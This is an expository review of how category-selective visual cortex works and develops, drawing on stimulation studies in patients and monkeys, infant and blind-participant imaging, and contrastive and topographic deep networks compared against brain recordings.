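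Monkeys cannot describe what they see when their cortex is stimulated. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for two macaques to show what the stimulation looked like. The researchers used a virus to make neurons in IT cortex sensitive to light and placed small lamps on its surface, each activating about a cubic millimetre of tissue. On every trial, a picture changed for 150 milliseconds and then changed back, and on half the trials a light pulse arrived at the same moment. The monkeys earned a reward for correctly reporting whether there had been a pulse.

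Random changes to the picture led the monkeys to falsely report stimulation on roughly 3% to 6% of trials. A program then made new pictures from those that had fooled the monkeys most often. After several rounds, it produced pictures that the monkeys mistook for stimulation about 70% of the time, even though they missed a reward with every mistake.

The pictures bred for a given site did not share a feature, as they should have if each site contributed a fixed one. An object-detection program found that the kinds of object added to different pictures for the same site overlapped by 0% in one monkey and 7% in the other, no more than for different sites. The monkeys were also worst at detecting stimulation when the screen was blank. Stimulating the same neurons apparently alters perception differently depending on what else is active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stimulating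 a site adds a face to everything. But the lamps could not record neural activity, so Shahbazi and colleagues do not know what the stimulated neurons preferred, and a site in the centre of a face patch might behave more like the one in Schalk's patient.

### Ten seconds without reading

Measured performance on a task is stronger evidence than a description of an illusion. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, stimulated a 38-year-old woman's brain through a pair of electrode contacts at the edge of the visual word form area, usually for ten seconds at a time. During stimulation, her accuracy at reading single words fell from 96% to 58%, and her average time to read a word correctly rose from 0.74 to 1.17 seconds.

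"I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she said. She read out the letters of six of the seven words the team tried this with. But her letter reading was also somewhat impaired. When letters appeared at nearly two a second, she named 17 of 52 during stimulation, compared with 51 of 52 before it.

She could still read numbers, name pictures, write words to dictation and match pictures by meaning. She could judge whether a spoken string was a real word, but made errors when the string was written. Stimulating eleven other contacts in the same part of the left hemisphere did not impair her reading. The disruption is stronger evidence that the word area has a special role in reading than any scan of it, because it spared picture naming, which also requires fine visual discrimination.

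Such cases are rare. The hospital carries out about 35 of these examinations a year, and Marchive and colleagues describe this as one of the few clear cases in almost two decades. This may be partly because surgeons place fewer electrodes in this area than further forward.

### Effects far from the electrode

Electrical current leaks from the stimulated site into neighbouring tissue, and the neurons it excites send signals along their connections to other regions. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, Angelini, Jacques and colleagues (2024) measured how far these effects travel in a 34-year-old man with 61 face-selective contacts across both hemispheres. He watched the kind of rapid sequence that Jacques and colleagues had used, in which every fifth picture is a face, while the team stimulated one of four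 face-selective sites for ten seconds.

Stimulating each site weakened the face response at 4 to 12 other contacts, some of them in the opposite hemisphere. Stimulation towards the back of the brain affected contacts in the anterior temporal lobe, and vice versa. The general response to pictures barely changed, even at contacts where the face response had almost vanished.

Distance from the stimulated site had no measurable effect on how much a contact's response weakened. If the current had simply leaked, the nearest contacts would have weakened most. For three of the four sites, the contacts with the strongest face responses tended to weaken the most. The disruption therefore seems to have travelled through connections among the face regions. Marchive and colleagues found the same thing with words. Current at the reading site weakened the response at 11 of 32 other contacts, especially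 the most word-selective ones.

These results weaken any claim that an effect arises at the stimulated spot itself. The illusory face on the box may have depended on activity in several face regions, and the woman's reading may have failed because tissue elsewhere lost its input. Stimulation does show that activity in the connected network influences perception, and that disturbing the network from that spot is enough to change what the person sees or can do.

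The man in Angelini's experiment noticed no change in the faces. Angelini and colleagues point out that his face recognition was already below normal and that each face appeared only for an instant. His case still shows that face-selective activity can drop sharply without an effect the person can report.

### A network chooses where to stimulate

Researchers usually pick stimulation sites from their recorded preferences and then see what happens. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used a deep network to predict the effect first. An ordinary network cannot do this easily, since current affects whatever lies near the electrode and the units of an ordinary network have no positions in tissue. The team therefore used networks whose units lie on a flat sheet, with training that encourages neighbours to respond alike. The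 procedure had four steps:

1. Two macaques viewed 4,000 computer-generated pictures while electrodes in IT cortex recorded their responses. The team moved a simulated electrode grid over the network's sheet until its 64 points responded as much like the real electrodes as possible. Each real electrode then had a matching place in the network.
2. For each candidate electrode, an image generator produced sequences of seven pictures that should gradually raise the response at that site.
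3. The team simulated current in the network and calculated how far it would shift choices between the two ends of each sequence.
4. They selected the combinations of electrode and pictures with the largest predicted shifts. The monkeys then saw a picture and chose which end of the sequence it matched, with current on some trials and none on others.

The simulation in step 3 adds activity to a unit at distance d from the electrode according to

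Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, 200) · exp(−d/λ)

where r₀ is a baseline of 30 spikes a second, f is the number of current pulses a second and γ converts pulses into spikes. The cap of 200 prevents unrealistic firing rates. λ sets how far the effect reaches and grows with the strength of the current. A unit at distance λ receives 37% of the effect at the electrode, and one at twice that distance receives 14%.

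The team ran the test twice. The second time, they allowed sites to lie closer together, which gave the network more candidate sites. One monkey's electrodes had deteriorated by then, so they tested only the other monkey.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation of predicted and observed shifts | 0.53 (p = 0.001) | 0.09 (p = 0.8) |
| Average shift in the intended direction | Not distinguishable from zero | Above zero (p = 0.043) |

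In the first experiment, the predictions accounted for about 28% of the variation in the observed shifts, and the correlation held in each monkey separately, at 0.58 and 0.53. The correlation could be substantial even though the shifts averaged close to zero, because the predictions only had to put the shifts in roughly the right order.

In the second experiment, current shifted the monkey's choices in the intended direction, but the network no longer predicted which sites would have the larger effects. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment showed both successful prediction and steering. They also had no time to test randomly chosen sites and pictures, which might have produced the same shift. The results are an early sign that a network can predict the effects of stimulation. They support prediction in two animals and the ability to steer choices in one.

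The team also turned the network's activity back into pictures. Simulated current at a face-selective spot on the sheet turned a cat's tail into an extra face and enlarged a bear's face. These changes are strikingly similar to what Schalk's patient described, but the pictures show what the model predicts, not what any monkey saw.

### Losing faces and losing objects

Prosopagnosia is the loss of the ability to recognise faces without a general loss of visual sharpness. According to *Multi-modal Mapping of the Face Selective Ventral Temporal Cortex*, it often follows damage to occipitotemporal cortex on both sides of the brain, especially to the fusiform gyrus. It can also follow damage to the right side alone or, occasionally, the left alone. People with the condition may fail to recognise a relative's face but know at once who it is from the voice, so they have not forgotten the person.

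Seeing a face as distorted doesn't necessarily prevent someone from recognising it. The neurologist Joachim Bodamer described a patient who saw a nurse's nose as twisted sideways and one eyebrow as too high, yet always recognised the nurse by face. The distortions that Schrouff and colleagues produced therefore don't show that the stimulated sites are necessary for recognition. Other stimulation cases provide stronger evidence that a site is necessary. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes a patient who temporarily could not tell unfamiliar faces apart when current reached a face-selective site in the right inferior occipital gyrus. That site had also shown the largest difference between responses to changing faces and to one repeated face.

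*Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* reports that injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neural firing, into a face patch changed how two macaques looked at faces. This is evidence that monkeys use these neurons in ordinary viewing, even when no task requires them to name or sort anything.

In semantic dementia, the anterior temporal lobes gradually degenerate on both sides, often more on the left, and patients lose their knowledge of what things are. One man could still direct his wife along a country route they had not driven recently, but had to ask her what the sheep in a field were. Patients do badly at naming pictures, matching words to pictures and judging whether an object has some property. They also have trouble with sounds, so someone who no longer knows what a cat is may get no more help from a miaow or the word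 "cat" than from a photograph.

Patients typically lose this knowledge in order, from specific features of meaning to general ones. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* recounts Elizabeth Warrington's 1975 description of three patients with this pattern. Such a patient might stop distinguishing a cat from a dog but still know that both are animals. The three patients kept their memory for events and many other abilities.

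A person with prosopagnosia has lost one visual route to knowledge that they can still reach by other routes. In semantic dementia, all the routes to knowledge about a given object fail, which suggests that the disease has damaged something they share.

### A hub, or connections without one

Karalyn Patterson, Matthew Lambon Ralph and their colleagues explain this pattern with the hub-and-spoke account. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* describes the spokes as parts of cortex that hold different kinds of information about an object, such as an elephant's shape, colour, smell, way of moving and name. The anterior temporal lobes are the hub, which combines information from all the spokes. The hub represents how similar things are in meaning, without containing pictures or sounds of them, so a person can treat two objects as the same kind even if they look,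 sound and feel different.

The account came partly from a computer simulation, in which a network with a hub learned to take one kind of information about an object, such as its outline, and supply the rest. Damage to the hub should therefore impair knowledge of every kind of object, through every sense, while damage to one spoke should mostly impair knowledge of objects for which that spoke's kind of information matters.

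The hub model can also explain why patients lose specific knowledge first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hub units represent a cat as (9, 4), a dog as (9, 2) and a hammer as (1, 3). If damage moves the cat's pattern to (9, 2.5), it is closer to the dog's usual pattern than to the cat's, but still about 8 units from the hammer's. The patient would therefore confuse cats with dogs long before confusing them with tools.

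Not everyone accepts that the brain needs a hub. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, describe the main alternative as a "distributed-only" view, in which a concept consists of linked information across many regions. On this view, the idea of a cat arises when the regions for its appearance, sound and movement are active together, with no further region to bind them. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* mentions another proposal, that language groups objects whose sensory features differ.

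Damage to regions that represent actions disproportionately impairs knowledge of tools and other objects people handle, according to *Concepts, Control, and Context*. This supports the distributed part of both accounts, since the hub account treats those regions as spokes. Semantic dementia is harder for a distributed-only account to explain, because damage centred on one part of the brain can affect knowledge accessed through every sense. The account could explain this if the disease severs connections between many regions at once or spreads further than scans suggest.

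A newer version of the hub account is less sharply divided, with information gradually losing its tie to any one sense as it moves from sensory cortex towards the underside of the anterior temporal lobe. *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes* found that the connections of the rest of the temporal lobe converge there, as a hub would require. This anatomy shows that signals could meet in the region, but not what the region does with them.

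### What lost tissue can locate

Damage from disease does not follow the boundaries of the regions that researchers want to test. *The ventral and inferolateral aspects of the anterior temporal lobe* notes that semantic dementia affects much of the front half of the temporal lobe, and that knowledge may not require all of it. *White matter network underlying semantic processing* reports that the exact location of the hub is still disputed. In frontotemporal dementia, the family of diseases that includes semantic dementia, shrinkage of the left fusiform gyrus correlates with how badly patients name things and understand words, so some researchers have argued that the hub lies there instead. But several regions shrink together in the same patients, so a correlation with any one of them is weak evidence about which one matters.

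Injuries can also cut the fibres that pass beneath the damaged cortex, which disables distant regions much as electrical current does. A slow disease gives the rest of the brain years to adjust, so a patient may still be able to do tasks that the lost tissue once supported. At least one person with lifelong prosopagnosia showed face responses in the fusiform gyrus much like other people's, so that activity is evidently not enough for normal face recognition.

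Nevertheless, people can lose the ability to recognise something by sight while keeping their knowledge of it, which these problems do not easily explain. The woman in Marchive's experiment could not read while current was applied, but she could still write words and recognise them by ear, so her vocabulary was intact. Similarly, people with prosopagnosia cannot recognise a person from their face but still know who that person is. Recognising faces and written words by sight therefore depends on posterior ventral temporal cortex and its connections, whereas much of what people know about them must be stored elsewhere or survive in other connections.

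The anterior temporal lobes are the best-supported candidate for the brain region underlying object knowledge that can be accessed through any sense. On the hub-and-spoke account, they link a cat's appearance, its miaow and the word "cat", but they don't store the complete concept, because knowledge of what a cat looks like still depends on visual cortex. Intact memory for events doesn't seem to be enough to preserve these links, even though the hippocampus, which supports such memory, also contains many concept cells.

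## Varying visual experience in infants, animals, blind people and networks

Nearly all the people in the experiments described so far had spent decades looking at faces, words and cats. To find out how much of that experience is necessary for category responses, researchers study young babies, monkeys that have never seen a face, and people born blind. They also train networks, because they can control all of a network's visual input.

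### Two-month-old babies in a scanner

O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned awake babies at about two months old and invited them back at nine months. The pictures grew on the screen to hold the babies' attention, and nursery rhymes played through headphones. The team discarded any run in which the baby moved too much for more than half the time, which left usable scans from 101 babies at two months and 44 at nine months. Seventeen adults saw the same pictures.

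The study used three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, birds, squirrels, crabs, rubber ducks, food, dishes, towels, trees, fences, shopping trolleys and supermarket shelves. The researchers left out faces and scenes because earlier studies had found responses to them in infants.

Data from one baby are very noisy, so the team compared patterns between babies. They aligned the brains to a template, correlated one baby's voxel pattern for a picture, such as a cat, with another baby's pattern for a different picture, such as a bird, and averaged the result over 14,108 pairings of scans. They repeated this for all 36 pictures to build a similarity matrix that contains only what the babies had in common. At two months, the average correlations in ventral temporal cortex were tiny, between −0.008 and 0.008, but when the researchers split the babies into two groups, the groups' matrices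 agreed well.

They then tested how well each matrix fitted a division between living and non-living things, after statistically removing the effects of size, elongation, colour and compactness.

| | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living versus non-living, ventral temporal cortex | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Large versus small objects, ventral temporal cortex | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |
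| Agreement between halves of the group, ventral temporal cortex | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.907 |
| Agreement between halves of the group, lateral object cortex | 0.032 | 0.301 | 0.957 |

The living/non-living correlation nearly tripled between two and nine months. The agreement between halves of the group rose much less, so cleaner data cannot explain most of the increase. The adult figure may be somewhat too high, because the team chose the pictures partly because they evoked strong, distinct responses in these same adults. At two months, two pictures of the same kind of thing also evoked more similar patterns than pictures of different kinds. In experiments that measure where babies look, babies show no sign of separating living from non-living things until about ten months.

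A two-month-old presumably doesn't know that cats are alive. At all three ages the rubber ducks were grouped with the animals, which suggests that the division depends at least partly on how things look. The four features leave out curvature, texture and details such as eyes and fur, and are a much cruder check than the 512-number description that He and colleagues used to match animals with tools.

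Lateral object cortex, which roughly corresponds to the lateral occipital complex, developed later. Responses there hardly agreed between the two halves of the youngest group, although signal quality was similar to that in early visual cortex. Lateral object cortex lies behind the ventral areas that already distinguished categories, so O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that category responses do not develop stage by stage from the back of the brain to the front. However, their method compares babies with one another, so it would miss lateral responses that were consistent within each baby but differed between babies.

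They suggest that lateral cortex may need experience of handling objects. Some evidence from adults fits this. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that left lateral cortex has overlapping responses to bodies, hands, and tools and other objects that people handle. These responses follow a gradient ordered by how closely each category is tied to action. Shape and the living/non-living division mattered more in ventral cortex.

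O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the babies' matrices with those of AlexNet. The trained network matched them better than the same network with random weights did, and ventral temporal cortex matched the late layers best. A version trained without labels gave similar results. The features that separate pictures in a two-month-old's brain therefore resemble those a network can learn from photographs, but babies may have learned them differently or not learned them at all. The researchers leave open whether two months of looking is enough to produce this arrangement or whether some of it is present at birth, but they doubt that learning explains everything, because vision is so blurred at this age.

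### Why infant studies give different ages

Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, reported that category responses start later. They recorded EEG from 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months while showing them picture sequences like those Jacques and colleagues had used in adults, in which every fifth picture belongs to one category. A response to faces appeared at 4 to 6 months, and responses to limbs, corridors and written characters followed at 6 to 8 months. Infants of that age can't read, so their response to characters must come from how the characters look.

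This order roughly follows what babies see. Yan and colleagues cite recordings from head-mounted cameras in which faces make up about 25% of the view in the first three months and hands less than 10%.

Functional MRI has detected selective responses to faces earlier. A first study of nine babies, in 2017, found areas that responded to faces and scenes but were not yet highly selective, according to the McGovern Institute's *A key brain region responds to faces similarly in infants and adults* (2021). In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used data from 33 babies in their main test. Even the younger half, aged two to five months, responded more to films of faces than to films of bodies, toys or landscapes in the part of the fusiform gyrus where adults have the fusiform face area. They showed no such preference where adults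 have the occipital face area, which is further back and closer to the late-developing lateral cortex.

Differences in method could explain these different ages. Kosakowski and colleagues showed colour films, mostly three seconds long, while Yan and colleagues showed grey still pictures on textured backgrounds for less than a quarter of a second each. Films are easier to see, but they also introduce differences in movement between categories. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone report that infant macaques responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes well before they responded more to still faces than to still objects. They suspect that movement and simple image properties caused the early effect. Kosakowski's films also showed moving hands and toys, which partly answers this objection.

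The methods also sample different tissue. Kosakowski and colleagues selected the 5% of voxels in each search area that most preferred faces and tested them on separate data. This let them find a small patch whose signal scalp electrodes would mix with signals from the surrounding cortex. O'Doherty and colleagues add that EEG results may largely reflect lateral cortex, which matured late in their own scans. O'Doherty's team also pooled more than 100 babies to find a faint signal, whereas Yan's youngest group had 17.

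Yan and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed a category response in the youngest babies, because the same recordings showed a clear general response to pictures. That shows the electrodes were working, but the extra response to one category is much smaller and easier to miss. The EEG results are better evidence of when a face response becomes strong enough to record at the scalp than of when it begins.

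### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Researchers can't control what a human baby sees, but they can control what a monkey sees. They first needed to know what normally happens, so in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) repeatedly scanned four macaques that had grown up among other monkeys. The macaques had no selective responses to faces at the start but developed them over the following months. By about 200 days, normally raised monkeys have several clear face patches.

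In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while hand-raising three macaques. The monkeys lived behind a curtain, where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. They had plenty of other things to look at, including toys, moving furry surrogates and their keepers' gloved hands, and staff played with them several times a day.

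The scans showed weak, inconsistent or no face patches in these three monkeys, while the four control monkeys had them in the usual places. The face-deprived monkeys did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the normal positions, and their hand patches were larger than those of the controls, averaging 311 voxels against 202. Their maps of the visual field were also normal. Because the loss was specific to faces, general damage from an unusual upbringing cannot easily explain it.

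The hand patches were centred where they normally are, slightly deeper in the same groove of the cortex than face patches would be, so they did not seem to have taken over the area that would have been face-selective. That area still responded to faces, but less than to hands or other objects.

An experiment like this cannot show by itself whether a face patch never formed or was present at birth and lost through disuse, and Arcaro and colleagues allow for both possibilities. The second is less likely because the monkeys that Livingstone and colleagues followed had no face patches early on. Face patches could still develop from an inborn plan that requires seeing faces to complete.

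It is less clear whether monkeys need experience with faces to prefer looking at them. The face-deprived monkeys did not look at faces more than at other things, and preferred to look at hands. But *Face processing in animal models*, a review, describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months and still preferred both monkey and human faces. An inborn preference for faces would not require an inborn face patch, since it could simply ensure that the cortex gets a lot of practice with faces.

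### Faces by touch and categories by sound

People born blind have never seen a face either, but they can still develop a face-selective brain area. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* (2020), N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* reports 15 sighted and 15 congenitally blind participants. In the blind group, the face-selective area was in the lateral fusiform gyrus, in the same place as in sighted people. Kanwisher told MIT News that the area can develop without visual input, but that visual input probably does play a role in sighted people.

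Other teams have used devices that turn pictures into sounds. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained congenitally blind adults to recognise faces this way, and their fusiform gyrus came to respond more to the trained faces than to other things conveyed by sound. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, report a similar preference on the left side. Because these participants learned to use the device as adults, the results show how the region can respond after training but are weaker evidence about what it did before.

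Ordinary sounds evoke category responses without such training. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports these responses in 14 congenitally blind people who listened to natural sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020) tested whether sounds produce the same arrangement of categories as pictures do. Sixteen people blind from early life and 17 sighted people heard sounds from eight categories of human, animal, object and place, and another 16 sighted people saw pictures from the same categories.

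| | Decoding accuracy (chance is 50%) | Similarity to the arrangement for pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people, pictures | 71% | – |
| Blind people, sounds | 57% | 0.34 |
| Sighted people, sounds | 54% | 0.10 |

The sounds evoked only faint category patterns, but in blind people these were arranged more like the patterns that pictures produce. However, sighted people's patterns for pictures split mainly into living and non-living things, while blind people's patterns for sounds split mainly into humans and everything else, with animals grouped with objects.

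Neither blind nor sighted people who listened to the sounds showed a clear living/non-living division in this cortex. The lack of a clear division in blind people may therefore come from hearing a cat instead of seeing one, rather than from a lifetime without sight. The division could still depend on having seen animals, which would fit its presence in two-month-olds, who have seen very little and know even less. Blind people know that a cat is alive, so this cortex evidently does not just reflect what a person knows about animals.

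Vision may also help to separate neighbouring functions in ventral cortex. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* draws this conclusion for faces and language by comparing sighted and congenitally blind adults.

### Inborn specialisation or general maps

Some researchers take these results as evidence that evolution has partly specified the category-selective regions. Faces, bodies and places mattered to our ancestors, the regions for them lie in much the same position in almost everyone, and the face region appears within months of birth and even without sight. In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2020), Kanwisher said that "there are endogenous constraints in the brain present at birth", in the form of connections to higher-level regions. She does not claim that babies are born with a finished face area. On her account, a patch of cortex would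 become a face area because of its connections, and information about faces could reach it from the fingers as well as the eyes. Kosakowski and colleagues found face-selective responses in the medial prefrontal cortex, which has a role in social judgement, in babies under five months, so at least one higher-level region is active early.

Arcaro and Livingstone argue that nothing specific to faces is inborn. In their account, a newborn's visual cortex already contains maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the view. Neurons for the centre of gaze have small receptive fields and so favour small, curved shapes, while those for the periphery favour large, straight ones. Because babies look straight at faces, faces repeatedly activate the cortex for central vision, which already favours curves, and this experience turns part of it into a face patch.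 Rooms and landscapes fill the periphery and so shape a different part of the map.

This explains why the patches lie in consistent positions without a plan for each category, and why some regions form that evolution could not have prepared. Reading produces a word region, children who played a lot of Pokémon developed a region for its characters, and young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed patches for them, again in consistent places.

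The blind participants are the hardest for this account to explain, because they have never looked at anything. Arcaro and Livingstone propose that the brain's maps for different senses line up, so that the part of visual cortex for central vision is linked to areas that handle fine detail in touch and hearing. They present much of this as speculation. The proposal might explain why touch activates that part of cortex, but it doesn't obviously explain the preference for faces, since the participants explored the other objects with the same fingertips.

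The results from monkeys and blind people don't contradict each other, because they test different things. The monkeys could see and had a rich visual world, so hands and toys could compete for cortex that would otherwise have responded to faces. People born blind have no competing visual input, and they have years of experience with faces through touch and voices. Their brain responses to faces therefore show that such responses can develop without sight, but not that they can develop without experience. The monkey results show that, in an animal that can see, hearing other monkeys and being able to touch its own face are not enough to build a normal face patch.

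Both accounts therefore need some inborn structure and some experience. They disagree over whether any of the inborn structure is specific to faces, and studies of visual deprivation and blindness have not isolated this factor.

### How contrastive learning works

A network can test part of the general account, because its programmer can leave out any rule about faces and see whether face-selective units appear anyway. The training also has to avoid labels, since babies do not get any. Contrastive learning is a common way to do this:

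1. Take a batch of photographs and make two altered copies of each, for example by cropping it in different places and changing the colours.
2. Run every copy through the network, which turns each one into a list of numbers.
3. Calculate how similar each list is to every other list.
4. Adjust the weights so that two copies of the same photograph become more alike, and copies of different photographs less alike.

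A typical loss has the same form as CLIP's, but the photograph's second copy replaces its caption, and all the remaining copies replace the other captions.

Suppose one crop of a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.9 with another crop of the same photograph, 0.8 with a picture of another cat and −0.2 with a picture of a lorry. With the sharpness setting τ at 0.5 and no other pictures, the loss is 0.66. If the similarity to the other cat fell to 0.1, the loss would drop to 0.27, so training pushes the two cats apart. Categories still emerge because the network has to match different crops of the same photograph, which requires features that survive cropping, such as fur or an eye. Other cats share those features, so pictures of different cats end up separated from one another but much further from pictures of lorries.

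### Selective units without labels

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs using a variant called Barlow Twins. Its loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch, between output i for the first copies and output j for the second copies. The first part makes each output agree about the two copies. The second part, weighted by λ, discourages different outputs from carrying the same information. Nothing here directly compares one photograph with another, but Prince and colleagues argue that the effect is much the same, because the outputs still end up distinguishing individual images.

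They then showed the network the pictures that researchers had used to locate category-selective regions in the Natural Scenes Dataset's participants, and looked for units that preferred one category. In one late layer, 35.7% of units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. With random weights, 14.6% did, but their preferences were weaker and, unlike the trained network's, did not persist with a second set of pictures. AlexNet also developed selective units when the team trained it with another contrastive method or with ordinary labels.

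The researchers silenced these units, setting their activity to zero, to test whether the network used them. They first added an output layer that learned to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the network's features. The correct category was among its top five guesses 61.5% of the time. Silencing the face units cut accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it affected most, while silencing the scene units barely changed accuracy on those ten. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units produced no such pattern.

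ImageNet has no face category, and the categories worst affected by silencing the face units were mainly dog breeds and things that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. This effect is only loosely like prosopagnosia, because the experiment did not test whether the network could still tell people apart. Silencing the word units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks and book jackets.

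Part of the result also follows from the network's design, in which units pass on only positive activity. Silencing the units that dogs activate most should therefore make dogs hard to recognise. It was harder to predict that the losses from silencing one group of units would be almost unrelated to the losses from silencing another, with an average correlation of 0.02. A single network with one general goal had developed partly independent routes, which makes it harder to infer an inborn module from a patient's selective deficit.

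Prince and colleagues trained another AlexNet only to recognise people's faces. It predicted responses in the fusiform face area less well than the first network's face units did, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.58. Training on varied images may therefore produce more brain-like face features than training on faces alone, but the images were not the only difference, because only the second network had labels.

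In the closest match to the monkey experiment, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from AlexNet's training set (*The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*). Units selective for faces still appeared, though they were less selective than usual, and the network was not significantly worse at recognising faces as faces or at telling them apart. The macaques that had never seen faces, by contrast, lacked normal face patches. The measurements were not equivalent, since functional MRI could miss face-selective neurons that are scattered instead of clustered, but this difference is a reason not to treat a trained network as a substitute for a growing brain.

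### A network laid out on a sheet

An ordinary network can develop face units but not a face patch, because its units have no positions. One remedy is to arrange the units after training. Doshi and Konkle (2023) did this in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* by fitting a smooth map to a trained network's features. The map had large zones for living things and for objects of different sizes, and regions selective for faces and scenes.

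Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, built position into the training itself. They took ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and placed the units of each layer on a flat sheet whose size matched estimates of the corresponding human cortex. Units that respond to nearby parts of the picture started out near each other. The network then learned from ImageNet by reducing a combined loss:

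total loss = contrastive loss + Σₖ αₖ SLₖ

SLₖ is the spatial loss of layer k, and αₖ, its weight, was 0.25 for every layer. The spatial loss is low when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. For example, if unit A is 1 millimetre from B and 10 millimetres from C, the loss is low when A's responses correlate at 0.7 with B's and 0.1 with C's, and high when the two correlations are swapped. Training reduces the loss by changing the network's connection weights, which changes what the units respond to while their positions stay fixed.

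With the spatial loss, the network identified 43.9% of objects, slightly fewer than the 48.5% it identified without it. Training with the spatial loss also gave an early layer a map of edge angles much like the one in macaque V1. On a score for how smoothly the preferred angle changes across the sheet, different training runs reached 0.64 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 for macaque V1 and 0.28 to 0.39 for networks without the spatial loss. A later layer developed patches for categories such as faces and places, similar in number and size to those in human ventral temporal cortex. Mehrer and colleagues used networks of this general kind to choose where to stimulate a monkey's brain.

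Impressively, the same two goals produce realistic maps at both ends of the pathway. But Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 by checking which value best matched brain data, so the agreement is partly due to fitting. Their tests for the later layer covered the smoothness, number, size and overlap of the patches, but not their location. The consistent position of the face area is one of the main facts that the inborn and general accounts are meant to explain.

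### From networks to babies

In these simulations, a general rule for telling images apart, applied to a large and varied collection of photographs, is enough to produce units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Adding a pressure for neighbouring units to respond alike makes the selective units gather into patches. These results are counterexamples to the argument that a face area must have a face-specific inborn plan because nothing else could produce one.

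The network results do not show that the brain lacks a built-in plan for category selectivity, because different causes can produce the same selectivity. AlexNet developed selective units both with and without labels, so the presence of these units does not show which training method was used. Similarly, selectivity in a baby's brain would not show whether the brain started with connections that favour faces.

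The networks' training data are also quite unlike a baby's experience. ImageNet consists of sharp photographs of things people chose to photograph, whereas a two-month-old has blurred vision and sees a continuous, moving view of a few rooms and people. A baby also hears and touches what it sees and, when older, picks it up.

Researchers have begun to train networks on more realistic material. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, compared CLIP with a network trained on 600,000 images and 37,500 snippets of speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. The network trained on the child's view resembled the ventral visual cortex of two-month-olds more closely than CLIP did, while CLIP was closer to that of adults. The child's viewpoint may explain the difference, but so may the amount of training data, since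 CLIP was trained on several hundred times as many images and infants have also seen less than adults.

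## Scoring deep networks against brain recordings

Researchers compare how closely different networks resemble visual cortex by scoring their brain alignment, a general term for how well a network's internal activity predicts or resembles brain activity. Teams that used different measures, recordings and networks disagree about whether networks that recognise objects better are also better models of the brain.

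### Better recognition, better prediction

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons in macaque IT cortex did. The more accurately a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses (recounted in Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons more closely than one trained directly to predict their responses. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped IT cortex, although the network trained on neural responses may have done worse because it had too few recordings to learn from.

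The same year, Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte compared networks with IT cortex using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They concluded that models trained with labels might explain IT cortex, but models trained without them did not. Self-supervised networks have since done well too, so labels no longer look essential.

In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned such comparisons into a public ranking called Brain-Score. For each set of neural recordings, it works roughly like this:

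1. The network processes the pictures that the monkeys saw.
2. A computer reduces each layer's activity to fewer numbers and fits a linear regression that predicts each neuron from them.
3. The layer that fits best then predicts responses in recordings that the regression did not use.

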